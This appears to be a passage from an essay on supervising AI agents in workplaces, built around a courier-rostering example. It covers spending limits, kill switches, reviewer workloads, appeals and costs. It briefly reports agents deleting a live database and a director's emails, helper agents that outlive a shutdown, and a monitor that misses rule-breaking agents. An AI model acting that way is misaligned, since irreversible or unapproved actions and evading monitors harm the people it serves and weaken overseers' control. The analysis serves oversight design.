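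Another of their simulations tested a monitor that compared the mix of actions the agents took with the mix the company expected. It typically raised an alarm 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that watched only for prohibited actions. But the researchers had arranged for the mix of harmless actions to change first, which favoured their method. The monitor would give no early warning if an agent broke a rule without first changing its other behaviour.

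Somebody at the depot should add up what all the agents have done to each courier, and compare the totals for men and women or for full-time and part-time staff. This check is useful and takes little work.

### Limits, stops and reversals

Hard limits work best when a company knows roughly what the right answer is. In one of IMDA's case studies, the data company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total payment, based on salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware blocks anything above it, regardless of what the agent has concluded. Citigroup's London desk lacked a comparable limit on the whole basket. Terminal 3's ceiling would not, however, stop the agent from paying two employees each other's salaries, because the total would be the same.

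When a decision needs approval and nobody is available to give it, IMDA recommends refusal by default. This works when an agent proposes taking away a courier's shift, because she keeps the shift, but it works poorly when a driver is ill at six in the morning and the agent wants to call a replacement. The company has to decide in advance, for each kind of decision, whether acting or waiting does less harm.

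Stopping an agent is harder if it has started others. Reid and colleagues warn that these helpers can keep running after the agent that created them has shut down. They recommend passing the stop signal on to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. Staff also need practice working without the agent. Knight Capital's technicians made the losses worse by removing the wrong code while the system was still trading, and staff at a depot that has never worked without its agent might handle a failure just as badly. Running the depot by hand for one day every three months would test the fallback and maintain the skills managers need to judge the agent's rosters. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want companies to measure those skills before they automate and retest them regularly.

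Some agent errors are serious only because they can't be undone. Reid and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database, and another agent that deleted a Meta director's emails while she watched. Holding deleted material for a week before erasing it would have made both incidents much less serious.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of them alone, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a person audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's solution for another 30%. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports that replacing the old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rate for any of the three groups.

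### Reviewers and auditors

People can read only so many decisions carefully, so Reid and colleagues propose capping each reviewer's workload. If the queue exceeds the cap, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. This is probably their most valuable suggestion, because companies under pressure usually ask the same people to approve faster.

IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers override agents and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or a very short response time may mean reviewers are approving without looking. Response times are useful, but an override rate means little unless the company also plants known errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

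Agents with broad goals are hard to audit because companies normally assess a system by listing what it might do, and nobody can do that for such an agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond trials because risk assessors won't approve them. The usual solution is to narrow the agent's task. That won't satisfy anyone who wants a general digital worker, but a depot loses little if its roster agent can only do rosters. The audit should also test the agents as a team, given what Shen and colleagues found.

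ARIA borrows a structure that banks already use. The business runs the agents and answers for customers' outcomes, a separate risk department challenges the business, and internal auditors check both. All three groups belong to the bank, and De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues admit that an institution testing its own controls has an incentive to find them effective. They want outside researchers to take part, with the right to publish bad results. They also warn that a company could produce all the right documents without changing anything.

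Their proposal gives affected communities a way to contest policies, but the nine elements of its minimum version include no procedure for a person to appeal an individual decision. A rejected applicant would have to depend on a monitor noticing the problem in aggregate data.

### Tested controls and untested designs

The oldest controls have the best evidence. Trading firms have used hard limits and kill switches for years, and regulators have documented cases where limits blocked huge errors and cases where they failed. Researchers have also measured how many mistakes human reviewers catch. Limiting permissions is routine in computer security, but it is less reliable when an agent can ask other agents for help.

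Controls designed specifically for groups of agents have much weaker support. ARIA's monitoring has worked only in its designers' simulations. IMDA's case studies describe systems that companies use, but the companies chose what to report, and nobody compared the results with and without the controls. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more freedom in stages as they prove reliable. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration rather than a trial. The idea is sensible, but it doesn't specify how long an agent must behave well before it deserves more freedom, and a long record of easy decisions is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare, difficult ones.

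There have also been few places to test these controls properly. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found some that used several agents, but had not yet seen a company deliberately connect its agents across different parts of the business. Nobody appears to have tested all nine controls together in an organization that agents largely run.

### Ordinary management or something new?

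People disagree about whether agents need a new kind of management. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a report by Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues for *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG, argues that traditional management frameworks will no longer work. A company buys and maintains machines, and it hires and trains people, but an agent needs some of both kinds of management. BCG's edition adds that 76% of surveyed executives see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

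That figure reflects executives' opinions of agents and is little help in deciding how to supervise them. Treating an agent as a worker may even weaken supervision. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggested that it does in firms that already list agents on their organizational charts.

IMDA holds that existing principles of accountability still apply and only need to be adapted for agents. Reid and colleagues agree for much of the work, since companies already know how to restrict permissions, separate duties, keep records and check suppliers. Company law also supports this view, since anyone suing over an agent's actions would usually sue the firm that deployed it.

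But Reid and colleagues think some of the differences are real. A failure can spread before anyone can step in, one flaw can appear in every copy of an agent at once, and dismissal and lawsuits don't deter an agent. Reid and colleagues leave open whether companies will eventually need a way to organize agents that doesn't imitate human management.

The traditional view is more convincing about who should answer for failures. If nobody at the depot can restore a courier's shift, the company has failed at ordinary management, and a new theory of agents won't help. The case for new structures is stronger on what to monitor, because few companies have had to add up the effects of hundreds of small decisions made within a minute, or shut down agents that created other agents. These controls would add to existing management, and most need only modest changes to software and procedures.

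Both sides assume there are enough people to supervise. Owners, reviewers and people who hear appeals all need time and authority. A company that used agents to replace nearly all its managers would lose the people these controls depend on. The problem would be worst in a company with no human members.

### The courier's complaint in a redesigned depot

Suppose head office reorganizes the depot to use these controls. The head of scheduling owns the roster agent and must approve its instructions and every version of the lateness rule after testing them on last month's rosters. The agent can read delivery records, forecasts and couriers' availability, but it can read couriers' messages only when they concern the roster. It can propose shift changes but can't edit the lateness rule.

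A separate program applies or blocks each proposed change. It adds up the changes from every agent and blocks any that would take away more than a third of a courier's usual weekly hours, unless the depot manager approves. The agent has no access to the program's settings.

The courier normally works five shifts of five hours. On Sunday, the agent proposes to give her Monday shift to a colleague because she has had four late deliveries in two weeks. She would lose 5 of her 25 hours, or 20%, so the program allows it. The agent then proposes to move her Tuesday shift as well. That would bring her loss to 40%, so the program blocks the change and alerts the manager. She keeps her other four shifts, and even several agents together can't remove them all without a person's approval.

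Suppose scheduling software applies a lateness rule and moves a worker's Monday shift to a colleague. A minute later, she gets a message explaining that software made the change under that rule. It lists the four deliveries counted as late and gives the name and number of the manager on duty. Her colleague can see that the shift is provisional until nine o'clock and that he will get a small payment if it is taken back. Without that notice and payment, correcting a mistake would move the harm to him.

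She replies at 19:20 that the road was closed. The manager opens the decision record, sees that the agent had no information about the closure, and confirms the closure on the council's website. At 20:05 he restores her shift. He also removes the four deliveries from her lateness count, because otherwise the agent could propose the same change next Sunday.

The head of scheduling now has to find out who else was late on that road. Perhaps three other couriers were, and one lost a shift without complaining. That courier gets a shift back too. The head of scheduling then adds road closures to the information the agent receives, which should prevent most mistakes of this kind.

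If the manager had rejected her appeal, she could have taken it to a couriers' representative and a personnel manager from outside the scheduling department. Together, they can restore shifts or order the company to pay for missed ones. The money comes out of the scheduling department's budget, so the people who set the rule have a reason to care when it goes wrong.

The design can't create work, so if parcel volumes halved, no roster would keep everyone above two-thirds of their usual hours, and the program would block most of the agent's proposals. Head office would then have to pay couriers for idle time or decide openly who should lose shifts, perhaps by sharing the cuts equally or rotating them. Either way, a person would have made the decision and could explain it.

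### What the controls would cost

The table gives an invented but plausible estimate of the human time these controls would take in a week when the agent moves 200 shifts.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Review 10 large cuts, at 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Review 10 random changes, at 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Hear 8 appeals, at 30 minutes each | 4 |
| Test and approve rules and instructions | 3 |
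| Rehearse the fallback and support the audit, averaged over the year | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

Without the agent, a manager might spend 8 hours writing the roster and 5 minutes on each of the 200 changes, or about 25 hours in all. The controls would therefore take more than half the time the agent saves. This comparison slightly overstates the time the controls add, because a roster written by a person would also produce appeals. The depot would also have to pay for the software, the outside auditor and a manager on call on Sunday evenings.

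Some of this work takes less time per depot as a company grows. Ten depots with the same agent and rules could share the three hours of testing and approval, but each would still need its own reviews and appeals. A company that budgets for an agent as if it needed no supervision will be tempted to cut the reviews and appeals first, because nobody outside the depot would notice for a while.

The time these controls take also depends heavily on how good the agent's decisions are. If poor decisions raised the number of appeals from 8 to 30 a week, hearing them would take 15 hours instead of 4. The controls would then take 25 hours a week in total, and the depot might do just as well writing its rosters by hand.
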